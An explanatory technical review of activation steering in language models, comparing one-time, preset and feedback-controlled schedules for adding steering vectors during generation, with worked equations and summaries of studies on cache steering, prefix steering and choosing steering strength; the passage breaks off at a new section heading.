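# Open-loop and closed-loop control for steering language model generation

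## How steering works and what open and closed loop mean

Activation steering changes how a large language model behaves while it runs. It needs no retraining because it leaves the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, unchanged. During generation, a program adds a vector to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers from which the model computes its next word, to make the text, for example, less toxic, sadder, or shorter. An operator can switch the steering off at any moment.

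An answer may run to thousands of words, so steering also requires a schedule for applying the vector. It can be applied once at the beginning, applied at a preset strength throughout, or adjusted in response to measurements of the model as it writes. Control engineers call the first two approaches open loop and the third closed loop, and several recent papers apply their vocabulary to language models. The choice of schedule depends largely on how steering at one word affects the words after it.

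### How a transformer writes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model takes the sequence so far and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A sampling rule picks one token and adds it to the sequence, and the model repeats the calculation.

Inside the model, every token has a vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. This vector passes up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so the vector at any point is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers below. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever is added to the stream stays there unless a later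 layer removes it. Steering relies on this property because it makes a vector added halfway up available to every layer above. After the top layer, a final step turns the stream into probabilities for the next token.

Attention, one of the two parts of every layer, moves information between tokens. For each token, the layer computes a key, which governs how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and a value, which is the content those later tokens receive. Earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model stores their keys and values in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, point out that no further layer transforms cached entries. If steering was on when the model processed a token, that token's altered keys and values remain in the cache after the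 steering stops.

### The steering vector

To build a steering vector, researchers collect two sets of texts, one that shows a behaviour and one that lacks it or shows its opposite. They run both through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer, average each set and subtract:

v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

*Activation Addition*, the 2023 method that made the approach popular, used a single pair of contrasting prompts. Work from 2024 replaced the pair with averages over many prompts, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026). Any two prompts differ in length, topic and wording as well as in the behaviour, and averaging tends to cancel these unrelated differences.

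*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) studies whether models act on good and bad internal states. Berg and Kaiser built a vector from 224 short first-person passages about positive states such as relief and serenity, and 224 about negative states such as dread. They averaged the model's middle-layer activations over each passage, then over each group, and subtracted the negative mean from the positive one. They then removed the ten directions along which neutral passages vary most, so that the vector would carry less of what ordinary prose has in common.

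Applying the vector takes one addition at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at one token and α is the strength. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses the simplest form of steering, adding αv at layer 40 at every token position, with v scaled to length one. It always takes the most probable next token, so any difference between two outputs comes from α alone. A negative α steers the model away from the behaviour. Directional ablation instead subtracts from h its component along v.

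The steering strength α is hard to interpret without a scale. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) steered towards fear and sadness with a strength of 30 on Google's Gemma 2 2B, but with 3 and 2.5 on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using vectors of length one on both models. Some researchers therefore state strength relative to the activation. In *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026), which shortens a model's reasoning by steering it away from self-doubt, α = 1 means that the added vector is as long as the activation it is added to.

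The same vector can also be used to measure the activation. The projection of h onto v, written ⟨h, v⟩, is a single number that shows how far h points in the direction of the behaviour. If v has length one, adding αv to h raises the projection there by exactly α.

### A timer and a thermostat

In open-loop control, the inputs are set in advance and do not depend on what the system does while running. For example, a heater on a timer might run from six to eight every morning, whether the room is freezing or already warm. A heater with a thermostat uses closed-loop control, also called feedback control, because the heat it supplies depends on the measured temperature of the room.

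The timer costs less than the thermostat and doesn't rely on a thermometer that could be faulty. It may work perfectly well if the owner knows how the room's temperature usually changes. The thermostat can adjust the heating when someone leaves a window open, but it works only as well as its thermometer. If it responds too strongly or too late, the room can swing between too hot and too cold.

| Term | In the heated room | In a steered language model |
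|---|---|---|
| State: what the system carries from one moment to the next | Warmth of the air and walls | The tokens so far and their cache entries |
| Input: what the controller can change | Heat from the heater | The strength of the push, or whether to push at this token |
| Reading: the number the controller uses as its measurement | The thermometer's temperature | Usually the projection of an activation onto v |
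| Setpoint: the target value of the reading | 20 °C | A chosen value of the projection |
| Error: setpoint minus reading | 3 degrees when the room is at 17 | How far the projection falls short |
| Gain: the factor that turns error into correction | Kilowatts per degree | Push per unit of error |
| Disturbance: an influence the controller did not choose | An open window | A change of topic, an unlucky draw of a token |

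Steering papers distinguish open from closed loop in much the same way. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, describes steering with a constant coefficient as open loop. Its alternative computes an error at every time step and adjusts the coefficients accordingly. To make a robot reach higher, for example, it uses a setpoint of twice the initial height. Sadness or caution in a text is harder to measure than height, so a controller for language usually has to use the projection as a stand-in.

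An open-loop input can vary. In one comparison, Eshraghi and colleagues decide at random whether to steer at each token, using a fixed probability. They rightly call this open loop, since the probability doesn't depend on what the model is doing. Their own controller raises the probability when the projection has lagged behind its setpoint. Vitenko's method is harder to classify because it adds its vector at paragraph breaks, whose positions depend on what the model writes. But it never measures doubt, the behaviour it is meant to reduce, so open loop is still the better description.

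The standard industrial controller adds up three terms:

u(t) = K_p × (error now) + K_i × (sum of past errors) + K_d × (change in the error)

The proportional term corrects in proportion to the present error. On its own, it usually leaves a steady-state error, a gap that remains after the system has settled. The integral term accumulates past errors, so even a small gap produces a growing correction if it persists. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps overshoot, which is movement past the setpoint before settling. Engineers call a controller that combines these terms a PID controller, after their initials.

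### Two directions for feedback: layers and tokens

A room changes along a single timeline, but a language model has two orderings that can serve as time, and papers on feedback do not all use the same one.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) treat layers as time steps in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*. Their method, PID Steering, defines the error at a layer as the difference in mean activations between two sets of prompts, and uses the errors from lower layers to set the correction at higher ones. A layer loop is this kind of feedback, from one layer to the intervention at later layers within a single forward pass. In a 36-layer model, the loop has at most 36 steps, and they all finish before the model produces the next token.

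Eshraghi and colleagues' controller takes a reading at each token and keeps a fading average of recent errors, which reaches back roughly five tokens at their settings. This is a token loop, in which feedback from one generated token adjusts the intervention on later ones. It can distinguish a brief dip from a sustained problem. A layer loop that restarts at every token has no record of earlier text unless the designer adds one. The two can be combined, with the layer loop setting the strength of the intervention at a token and the token loop determining whether to intervene there at all.

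### How a push reaches later tokens

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes the three ways that steering a model at the tenth token of an answer could affect the hundredth.

Steering at the tenth token can affect later tokens through the cache, because they attend to the tenth token's altered keys and values even if nobody steers again. It can also affect them through the text. If the push changed which word the model produced, that word stays in the context and would affect any model that processed the text, steered or not. The operator can also steer again at the eleventh token, the twelfth and so on, which acts on those tokens directly.

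Experimenters can separate the effect of the cache from that of the text by holding the words fixed. Berg and Kaiser had models write passages about two meaningless "zones", steered the model towards a good or bad state during the passages about one zone, then switched the steering off and asked which zone it would choose. They then ran the same words through the model without steering, which replaces the steered cache with a clean one. The words alone shifted the choice, and the steered cache shifted it further. In a second version, where an unsteered model wrote all the text, steering the model only while it processed that text still shifted the choice. The cache effect was robust in five of the seven open models they tested, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters.

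Vitenko's test suggests that steering has a much weaker effect through the cache. He took 789 answers (1.93 million tokens) from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and computed the probability of every token with and without steering at paragraph breaks. Right after a steered break, the probabilities changed by a median factor of 793. Everywhere else, where only the cache could carry the effect, the median ratio between the two probabilities was 1.00, and 99.1% of ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2.

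These findings conflict less than they appear to. Vitenko steered about one token in a hundred and averaged over all the others, most of which had little to do with doubt. Berg and Kaiser steered whole turns of a conversation and then asked a question to which those turns were directly relevant. A trace of steering in the cache may have little effect on most tokens and still change a decision that depends on it.

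In a token loop, the layer being measured limits which effects of a push the loop can detect. A push at layer 16 changes cache entries only in the layers above 16. Eshraghi and colleagues both steer and measure at layer 16, taking the reading before the push. At the next token, the push therefore cannot affect their reading through the cache and can affect it only by changing the words.

### A one-number model

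It helps to have a picture simple enough to calculate with. Let s(t) stand for the level of the behaviour at token t, say how sad the text is, in arbitrary units. Eshraghi and colleagues analyse their controller with an equation of this form, to which they add a random disturbance:

s(t+1) = φ s(t) + (1 − φ) b + g u(t)

The persistence φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the current level that carries over to the next token. The unsteered level b is the level at which the text would settle without steering. The input u(t) is 1 when the operator steers and 0 otherwise, and g is the effect of one steered token. Of the three routes, φ combines the cache and the text, and g u(t) represents renewed intervention.

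This example uses φ = 0.8, g = 0.3 and b = 0, which are chosen for easy arithmetic and not measured on any model. Steering a single token raises the level to 0.3. The level then falls by a fifth at each step, to 0.24, 0.19 and 0.15, and is about 0.04 nine tokens after the peak.

If we steer every token, the level rises to 0.3, then 0.54, then 0.73, and settles at g/(1 − φ) = 1.5. There, it loses a fifth of its value, or 0.3, at each step, and each new push adds the same amount.

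The topic then changes, for example from a funeral to a football match, and b drops to −1. The push stays the same, and the level falls towards b + g/(1 − φ) = 0.5. Nothing corrects this fall because u(t) does not depend on s(t). The steered text is still 1.5 units sadder than the unsteered text would have been, which is enough if the operator wanted a shift, but if they wanted a fixed level of sadness whatever the subject, two thirds of it has been lost.

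Most of the disagreement about schedules can be framed as a disagreement about φ. If φ is raised to 0.99 and nothing else changes, a single push still has half its effect after 69 tokens, which makes steering once look attractive. But the effect of constant steering at the same strength then climbs towards 30 instead of settling at 1.5, far beyond what the operator is likely to have wanted. In this model, the longer each push lasts, the more repeated pushes add up. Measurements are needed to determine whether real effects fade or accumulate.

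The equation is a useful simplification. It treats every steered token as having the same effect, but in experiments by Eshraghi and colleagues, the choice of which tokens to steer changed the result even at equal budgets. It also makes influence decay at a steady rate, but attention lets a token draw on a sentence from ten pages earlier as readily as on the last one. Their main tests used continuations of at most 128 tokens, on models of 2 and 8 billion parameters, so even a good fit there would not show what happens over a long document.

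One-time, preset and closed-loop steering are different ways of choosing u(t). One-time steering intervenes on the prompt, its cache or the first few tokens and then stops, on the assumption that the cache and the text will carry the effect forward. Preset steering continues throughout generation, with a strength and schedule fixed beforehand, because a fading effect needs renewing and a few trials can find a strength that works. Closed-loop steering takes a measurement at each token and uses the error to set the next intervention, because nobody can know in advance how the topic, the prompt and random sampling will affect the text.

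## The case for steering once at the start

Users already control language models with a one-time intervention, the prompt. An instruction such as "answer politely" enters the context before the model writes anything, and it can still affect the last sentence of a long answer. Zhu and Zhu reason that an early change to the activations could do the same. Once that change has steered the model toward the desired behavior, further changes may add little control while continuing to disturb its other computations.

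A prompt affects later tokens by the same two routes as an early edit, the cache and the text. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) precomputed and loaded the cache for a set of background passages, then compared the model's answers with those it gave when the same passages were in the prompt. Over 700 questions on two 8-billion-parameter models, the answers were identical. Anyone who writes a prompt is therefore indirectly choosing cache entries, which an operator with access to the model can also change directly.

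### How prompting compares with steering

Prompting often beats conventional steering, which strengthens the argument. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods on four models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All three steering methods keep intervening as the model writes. In one task, the model had to bring a given concept, such as a colour, into answers to neutral requests like "Tell a story". When steering succeeded, the text became less fluent and less relevant to the request, partly because it repeated itself. Prompting and fine-tuning did better on this task, but steering did better at removing toxic language. Steering was much weaker on instruction-trained models, the kind most people use. The texts were at most 100 tokens long, but a check at 300 tokens gave similar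 results.

Prompting and steering differ in more than timing, so these results don't show that the length of the intervention causes the damage. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) suggest another cause in *Steer Like the LLM*. They treat prompting as a form of activation steering and find that popular steering methods imitate it poorly because a prompt's effect on the activations varies from token to token. Their method uses the activations to compute a separate steering strength for each token. It outperforms existing steering methods and compares well with prompting at inserting concepts and adopting personas, but prompting remains stronger on complex instructions.

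On this account, the problem is steering with the same strength at every token, so steering could continue throughout the answer if its strength varied. A defender of one-time steering can reply that the effect of a cache edit already varies. Each later token attends more or less to the edited entry, depending on what the model is computing at that point.

### Cache steering

Belitsky and colleagues use cache steering mainly to make small models reason in steps before they answer. They start with pairs of prompts that contain the same example questions, followed by the same new question. The example answers include reasoning steps written by GPT-4o in one prompt, but only the final answers in the other. They then average the differences between the paired prompts, as for an ordinary steering vector, but use the last token's keys and values. This gives one key difference, S_k, and one value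 difference, S_v, for each layer.

To steer, they let the model process the user's prompt and fill its cache as usual. They then change the entry of a single token at every layer:

K* = K + c_k S_k

V* = V + c_v S_v

The coefficients c_k and c_v set the strength of the edit. The edited token is usually the last token of the marker that opens the model's turn, because the difference vectors were taken from the same position. A neutral token, such as a line break, follows it so that the model reads the edited entry when it chooses its first word. The model then writes without further intervention.

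In nearly all of the final settings c_k is zero, so the method usually edits only the values. Pustovit's explanation is that these models rotate each key by an amount that depends on the token's position, so adding keys from different positions scrambles them, while values are not rotated. When Pustovit edited keys as well as values in a coding task, the share of syntactically valid outputs dropped to 27%.

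Belitsky and colleagues prefer to edit the cache once because they expect the effects of repeated steering to compound. Suppose a program adds a vector at layer 10 for every token. Higher layers transform each addition further, and the next token takes in part of the result through the cache before receiving its own addition. Small additions could accumulate into oversteering, where the text degenerates. Cached entries aren't transformed any further, so editing the entry at layer 10 doesn't change the edited entry at layer 11. A program can therefore edit the cache at every layer without one edit feeding into the next.

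This is a good reason to expect a single edit to be gentler, but it doesn't rule out build-up. The first generated token attends to an edited value at one layer, and the result passes up to the next layer, where the token attends to another edited value. Its own cache entries then hold a trace of the edits. When the researchers steered a 360-million-parameter model towards a format that opens with "Strategy:", some answers repeated that word in a loop, which they attribute to possible oversteering.

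Their accuracy results are mixed. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, scored as follows on school science questions (ARC-Challenge), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), everyday physics (PIQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K):

| Task | No intervention | Prompt: "Let's think step by step" | Activation steering | Cache steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 74.3% | 77.1% | 74.2% | 79.3% |
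| CommonsenseQA | 70.3% | 72.6% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| PIQA | 69.4% | 76.9% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| GSM8K | 68.5% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 67.2% |

Across six models and these four tasks, cache steering beat no intervention in 20 of 24 cases, though by less than a point in about a third of those. It beat activation steering in 19 cases and the five-word prompt in only 13. The results on GSM8K were weak, plausibly because models already reason step by step on such problems without steering. Llama-3.2-3B's answers grew only from 171 to 179 tokens on GSM8K, compared with 175 to 407 on PIQA.

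The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gained more. The cache edit raised its accuracy on competition mathematics problems from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the step-by-step prompt lowered it to 62.7%. On graduate-level science questions, the prompt and the cache edit both raised accuracy from 40.4% to 44.9%.

Cache steering and activation steering differed in more than when they intervened. Cache steering edited every layer, while activation steering acted at a single layer with one of three candidate strengths, so a wider search might have closed some of the gap. The difference in speed is easier to interpret. On one processor, cache steering took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as the unsteered model, and activation steering took about 15.

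Step-by-step reasoning is also a favourable case for a single edit because the text helps to sustain it. Once a model has written "Step 1", it is likely to continue to "Step 2" whether or not any steering remains in the cache. Pustovit tested a behaviour that earlier text does less to sustain, writing code that checks its inputs and handles errors. On a scale from 0 to 9, a one-time edit to cached values raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.60 to 1.93 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 1.47 to 2.47. With the same guidance as text in the prompt, the models scored 3.67 and 3.80.

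Editing only once limits how often the operator disturbs the model, but a single strong edit can still do a lot of harm. When Pustovit raised the edit's strength from 2 to 3, the share of valid outputs from Qwen3-8B fell from 100% to 20%. In a separate test, Pustovit edited the cache to make answers more formal while the model answered factual questions from background passages. Accuracy held at about 73% up to a strength of 0.7 and fell to 40.5% at a strength of 2.

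### Can one edited token replace a prompt token?

Zhu and Zhu propose Prefix Steering, which adds an ordinary steering vector to the residual stream at the final token of the prompt, and sometimes at the next few tokens, and then stops. They connect this to prompting by proving that, under certain conditions, editing one existing token can affect an attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer's attention) exactly as an extra prompt token would.

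For the token in hand, the head computes a vector called the query, q. It gives each visible token the weight w = exp(q·k/√d), where k is that token's key and d is the number of entries in the key. The output is the weighted average of the values:

output = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose that the last token of the prompt has weight 3 and value 10, and that an added instruction token would have weight 1 and value 2. (Real values are vectors, and these numbers are only for illustration.) Together the two tokens would contribute 3 × 10 + 1 × 2 = 32 to the top of the fraction and 4 to the bottom. The last token can contribute the same amounts alone if its weight rises to 4 and its value falls to 8. In general, with t for the existing token and p for the added one, steering has to produce:

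new weight = w_t + w_p

new value = (w_t v_t + w_p v_p) / (w_t + w_p)

A single added vector r must satisfy both conditions. The second condition fixes only part of r, since some directions in the residual stream have no effect on the value. If at least one of those directions changes the weight, adding the right amount of it to r satisfies the first condition too. Zhu and Zhu's theorem assumes that such a direction exists, and under that assumption the match is exact.

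The theorem's match is exact for one head, one layer and one query, with the rest of the context held fixed. In a running model, the edit also changes the queries and the context at higher layers, and all the heads in a layer must share one r. Zhu and Zhu state that the theorem does not establish a match across a full forward pass.

They do work out what happens when the query changes, as it does at every new token. The same r continues to match for a whole family of queries, those that leave two ratios unchanged: the weight of the added token relative to the existing one, and the factor by which steering multiplies the existing token's weight. For any other query, let ρ be its distance from this family. The difference between the steered and the prompted output is then at most

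D × (2‖k_p − k_t‖ + ‖W_K r‖) / (4√d) × ρ

and never more than D. Here D is the largest distance between any two of the original values, and W_K r is the change that r makes to the key. The bound grows in proportion to ρ, so a small change of query can cause only a small error.

Measurements on the open model OLMo 3 7B are consistent with this. The error was very small when ρ was zero and grew with distance, even though the model includes position encoding and normalisation, which the proof leaves out. The error also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens the edit had to imitate. This limits the analogy, because a useful instruction usually takes several tokens.

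The vector r also depends on the prompt, context and query, so it can't serve as a general steering vector. For their behavioural tests, Zhu and Zhu use the usual difference of means, which points partly in the same direction as r. The theorem makes steering at one token plausible, but experiments are needed to find out how well it works.

### Trading duration for strength

If an operator steers fewer tokens, each push presumably has to be stronger. Zhu and Zhu derive by how much, again for a single head with a fixed context. To replace pushes of strength λ at several positions with one push at position j, the matching strength is:

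β* = λ × (total attention weight on all the steered positions) / (weight on position j)

If every token has equal attention weight, one push has to be as strong as all the small ones combined, so steering 128 tokens at 0.1 corresponds to steering one token at 12.8. If continuous steering would push two positions at strength λ, and the one chosen for the single push gets a quarter of their combined weight, that push needs a strength of 4λ. The match is approximate because pushes also change the attention weights. In a test on OLMo 3 7B, the matched strength, β*, gave the smallest average error of the strengths tested. It isn't necessarily the best setting in practice, since imitating continuous steering exactly might also reproduce the damage it does.

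Zhu and Zhu's main experiments measure behaviour directly in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. The five tasks are refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, and ending a mathematical solution in either of two prescribed formats. They compared steering at one token, at five tokens and throughout the answer. They tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical length of an activation, and kept the one that gave the most control among those that preserved at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on a capability test.

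Steering one or five tokens often gave much of the control of continuous steering and preserved more capability. Continuous steering gave stronger control in some cases. On harmful requests to OLMo 3 7B, steering for longer gave modestly more control but lost more capability. Ordinary prompting did well on positive tone, politeness and one of the two formats, while steering did better on refusals and the other format.

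The search over strengths may have put continuous steering at a disadvantage. Each candidate strength is ten times the one before, and a push repeated for hundreds of tokens probably needs finer adjustment than a single push. If 0.1 is too weak and 1 ruins the text, the search misses any good value in between.

On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu also tested schedules that gradually weaken the steering and two adaptive policies that reset its strength at every token. These policies achieved more control than short prefixes in several settings, but they did not consistently improve both control and capability. Zhu and Zhu took the adaptive policies' main constants from the original papers but chose the strength of Prefix Steering for each model and task. The tasks also left little need for adaptation, because the goal stayed the same throughout and nothing in the set-up worked against it midway.

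The two formatting tasks are the best evidence that brief steering at the start can affect text much later. The model has up to 4,096 tokens to solve a problem from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Its last line must read "The answer is", followed by the result, either in a box (a piece of mathematical markup) or in plain text. Zhu and Zhu built the steering vector by taking the model's activations on problems with the format instruction and subtracting its activations on the same problems without it. They then left the instruction out and steered only at the start. Over 400 test problems, this early steering influenced the format of the final line, which comes after all the reasoning.

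Steering beat prompting on one format, plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models habitually put mathematical answers in boxes, so a request for plain text has to overcome that habit. The result is encouraging for one-time steering, although it concerns a single line at a predictable point. The experiment also doesn't show whether steering affected the answer's format through the cache or through the words of the reasoning.

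### Vectors trained for the prompt alone

The methods so far compute a vector from averages and then look for where to apply it. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (ICML 2026), Bao, Li and colleagues instead train a vector for use on prompt tokens only. They freeze the model, give it instructions with sample answers that feature a chosen concept, such as biochemical compounds, and adjust the vector v and its strength α to make those answers more likely. Because the push is the product αv, a higher learning rate for one requires a proportionally lower rate for the other. Since the strength is trained along with the direction, the operator doesn't have to search for the right strength for each vector.

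Their preferred version adds the push to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt and to no tokens after it. It works mainly by changing what those tokens leave in the cache. Editing the whole prompt made the concept more present in the answers but made the answers worse overall.

Bao and colleagues compared this with prompting and with vectors that they trained the same way but applied to every token. The first column below gives scores from 0 to 2 on the AxBench benchmark, which combine how well an answer includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent text. The other two columns come from school mathematics problems with prompts of about 1,000 tokens. Each cell lists results for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B, in that order.

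| Method | AxBench score | Mathematics accuracy | Steering score on the mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 79% / 93% / 97% | – |
| Prompting | 0.70 / 1.08 / 1.06 | 61% / 89% / 93% | 1.03 / 1.33 / 1.47 |
| Vector on every token | 0.77 / 0.89 / 0.98 | 6% / 4% / 7% | 0.70 / 0.75 / 0.90 |
| Vector on four prompt tokens | 0.80 / 0.91 / 1.10 | 50% / 67% / 79% | 0.39 / 0.58 / 1.08 |

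The accuracy column is the strongest evidence in this debate that continuous steering does damage. Steering at every token left the models barely able to solve problems, while editing only four tokens preserved most of their ability. Prompting did even less harm, and it also steered better on the long prompts. On those prompts, the prompt-only vector lost much of its effect in the two smaller models, presumably because four edited tokens have less influence among a thousand. A long answer might dilute an early edit in the same way, but the AxBench answers had only 128 tokens, too few to show this.

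Bao and colleagues also warn that ordinary steering vectors do not convert simply into prompt-only ones, because the two work by different mechanisms and have different optimal directions. Prefix Steering nevertheless reports good results from applying ordinary vectors at the final prompt token. The difference may be due to the tasks. Instruction-tuned models can already refuse and be polite, so a small change may be enough to select one of these behaviours. Working biochemistry into an answer about Christmas colours takes a larger change, and may require a vector trained for prompt-only steering.

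### What a single push cannot do

The main objection to steering once is that the operator can't respond if the topic later changes, the user argues back, or random sampling takes the text in an unwanted direction. In the one-number model from the previous section, a single push always fades because the behaviour can settle at only one level. One-time steering works only if the push fades very slowly or if the behaviour has a second stable level that a brief push can move it to.

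Refusals seem to fit the second description. In an example from Zhu and Zhu, steering at one token leads the model to open with "Sorry", and the rest of the answer continues as a refusal without further steering. A moderate degree of sadness fits less well, since a text can become slightly more or less sad at any point and nothing obvious keeps the level steady.

Defenders can answer that a prompt can't respond to the model's output either, yet people rely on prompts every day. The model can draw on an early instruction when it becomes relevant and otherwise give it little weight, and the formatting results suggest that an early push can work similarly. In a conversation, the operator can also edit the cache again whenever the user sends a new message, although steering then becomes a preset schedule of widely spaced pushes.

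It is harder to show that steering once can withstand opposition. Bao and colleagues tested this with prompts that told the model to avoid the concept they were steering towards. Prompting resisted these instructions least. Vectors applied to every token at full strength resisted them best, but the same vectors ruined the models' arithmetic. Vectors applied only to the prompt offered a better balance between resistance and capability. The opposing instruction was present from the start, when the steering was applied, so the test doesn't cover opposition that appears halfway through.

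Zhu and Zhu say that the right duration depends on the task, and they call for tests on longer texts and on tasks that need control at several stages. To refuse a request or write the final line of a mathematical solution, the model has to do one thing at one point. Nobody has yet shown that steering only the first token can keep a story equally sad through forty pages and several changes of scene.

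## The case for a preset push throughout generation

Some behaviours have to hold at every word. If an answer must be entirely in lower case, a single capital letter on the last line violates the requirement. Preset steering suits such behaviours because the push continues for as long as the model writes.

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, tested constant steering on this task with an instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 9B. The model never wrote entirely in lower case unprompted. A written instruction raised its success rate to 80%, while a constant push along a difference-of-means vector raised it to 95.6% without an instruction. On upper case, the same kind of vector reached 65.5%, slightly below the instruction's 70.1%. Xie didn't test whether the push could have stopped early. Writing in lower case makes the model more likely to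 continue in lower case, so some of the pushes may have been unnecessary.

Constant steering is also the field's default. Contrastive activation addition followed *Activation Addition* in 2024. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2024 method as its example of adding the vector to each new token. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) calls a fixed coefficient the simplest approach and applies it either to all tokens or only to generated tokens.

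A preset push has the practical advantage of not relying on measurements of the text, so measurement errors can't affect it. They can affect a closed-loop controller. For example, if its measure of sadness rises whenever a text mentions grief, the controller may stop steering towards sadness in the middle of a cheerful article about grief counsellors.

A preset push is also easier to test. The operator can try several strengths on a few hundred prompts and then deploy exactly the push that worked. A feedback controller applies different pushes to different texts, and the test prompts may not include the ones that make it push too hard. But the effect of a fixed push can also vary from text to text, so its test results are reliable only for texts like those tested.

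### Choosing the strength

An operator who won't adjust the strength during generation has to get it right beforehand. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* analyses this choice in a simplified language model. Each context has a single vector, a linear map turns that vector into next-token probabilities, and training has reproduced the probabilities in the data exactly. Steering then changes the probability of a token z from p(z) to:

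p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / (the sum of p(z′) e^(αM(z′)) over all tokens z′)

M(z) measures how closely the token z is associated with the behaviour. It is the average log-probability of z after the contexts that show the behaviour, minus its average log-probability after the contexts that lack it.

Suppose we steer a model towards joy and it has only three words to choose from. We invented the values of M and the starting probabilities for illustration.

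| Strength α | "ecstatic" (M = 2) | "happy" (M = 1) | "table" (M = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 20% | 74% |
| 3 | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 94% | 6% | under 1% |

"Happy" becomes more likely at first and then less likely. A word gains probability only while its M is above the average M of all the words, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering raises that average, and once it passes 1, "happy" loses probability to "ecstatic". In the full theory, the probability of nearly every token rises and then falls, and tokens that belong to the behaviour peak at higher steering strengths than tokens that don't.

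The combined probability of the two joyful words rises from 10% to 26%, 87% and nearly 100% as the push gets stronger. A test that only checks whether joy is present would therefore give the strongest push the highest score, even though the model is by then repeating one word. The useful settings are in the middle, where joyful words are likely and the model still has several to choose from.

The same paper measured these curves on eleven language models of up to 8 billion parameters, for concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. Most of the tokens it tracked rose and fell as predicted, but a few kept rising. The overall presence of a concept usually followed an S-shaped curve, except in some cases where strong steering made the model produce punctuation. At extreme strengths, a transformer's output depends only on the steering vector and not on the prompt. These experiments steered the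 tokens of the prompt, so they show how the output changes with steering strength but not what happens when steering continues through a long answer.

The theory also puts a price on small pushes. Cross-entropy measures how poorly a model predicts real text, and near α = 0 steering raises it by about:

½ α² × (the variance of M(z) under the model's predictions, averaged over contexts)

Doubling a weak push therefore roughly doubles its effect on the behaviour but does about four times the damage. This favours spreading the steering over many tokens. If damage added up across tokens, ten pushes of strength 1 would do a tenth of the damage of one push of strength 10. However, the formula holds only for weak steering, and it leaves out any damage that one push does to later tokens, which is what defenders of one-time steering worry about most.

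The paper proposes choosing α in two steps. The operator first finds the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searches below it for the value that brings out the behaviour most without exceeding a set loss of quality. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) follow much the same procedure, raising α while steering every token and stopping just before fluency falls sharply. The value they chose depended on the behaviour, even for the same model. On Gemma 2 2B, they used 35 for reducing toxicity and 30 for inducing fear.

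### How much steering each position tolerates

How strong the push can be before a model's answers break down also depends on which tokens receive it. Gao and colleagues tested four choices of tokens on two small chat models. For each choice, they multiplied a difference-of-means vector by increasing factors until most answers were corrupted by nonsense, broken symbols or heavy repetition.

| Tokens steered | Factor at breakdown, Gemma 2B | Factor at breakdown, Llama 2 7B |
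|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All prompt and generated tokens | 3 | 3 |

These are breaking points, so a usable setting has to be lower. A position with a higher breaking point isn't necessarily better to steer, since a push there may have less effect. For example, Zhu and Zhu's rule for trading duration against strength suggests that a push of 50 on the last prompt token roughly matches a push of 5 on every prompt token if the last token receives a tenth of the attention that goes to the whole prompt.

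In the two middle rows, steering every generated token broke the models at the same factor as steering one prompt token. This counts against the simplest kind of build-up, in which each push adds its full effect to what remains of the earlier ones. In the one-number model with a persistence of 0.8, constant steering settles at five times the effect of a single push, so Gemma should have broken down at a factor of about 10 instead of 50. With a persistence of 0.99, the effect after 32 tokens would have been about 27 times as large as that of a single push.

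They don't rule out accumulation, though. The last prompt token has an unusually direct influence on how the answer begins, so it doesn't represent ordinary tokens well. Gao and colleagues also stopped every answer at 32 tokens. Text collapse under constant steering can take time to appear, and a model that starts to repeat itself after 200 tokens would have passed this test.

The bottom row points the other way. If the harms from steering the prompt and the answer simply added up, Gemma should break down at a factor of about 4.5, which would use 90% of the prompt's tolerance and 9% of the answer's. It broke down at 3, and Llama shows a similar gap. The factors look rounded, so this is weak evidence, but it fits Belitsky and colleagues' concern that new pushes compound with the altered entries already in the cache. Operators who want to steer throughout an answer probably have more room for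 error if they don't steer the prompt.

### Letting the push fade on a timer

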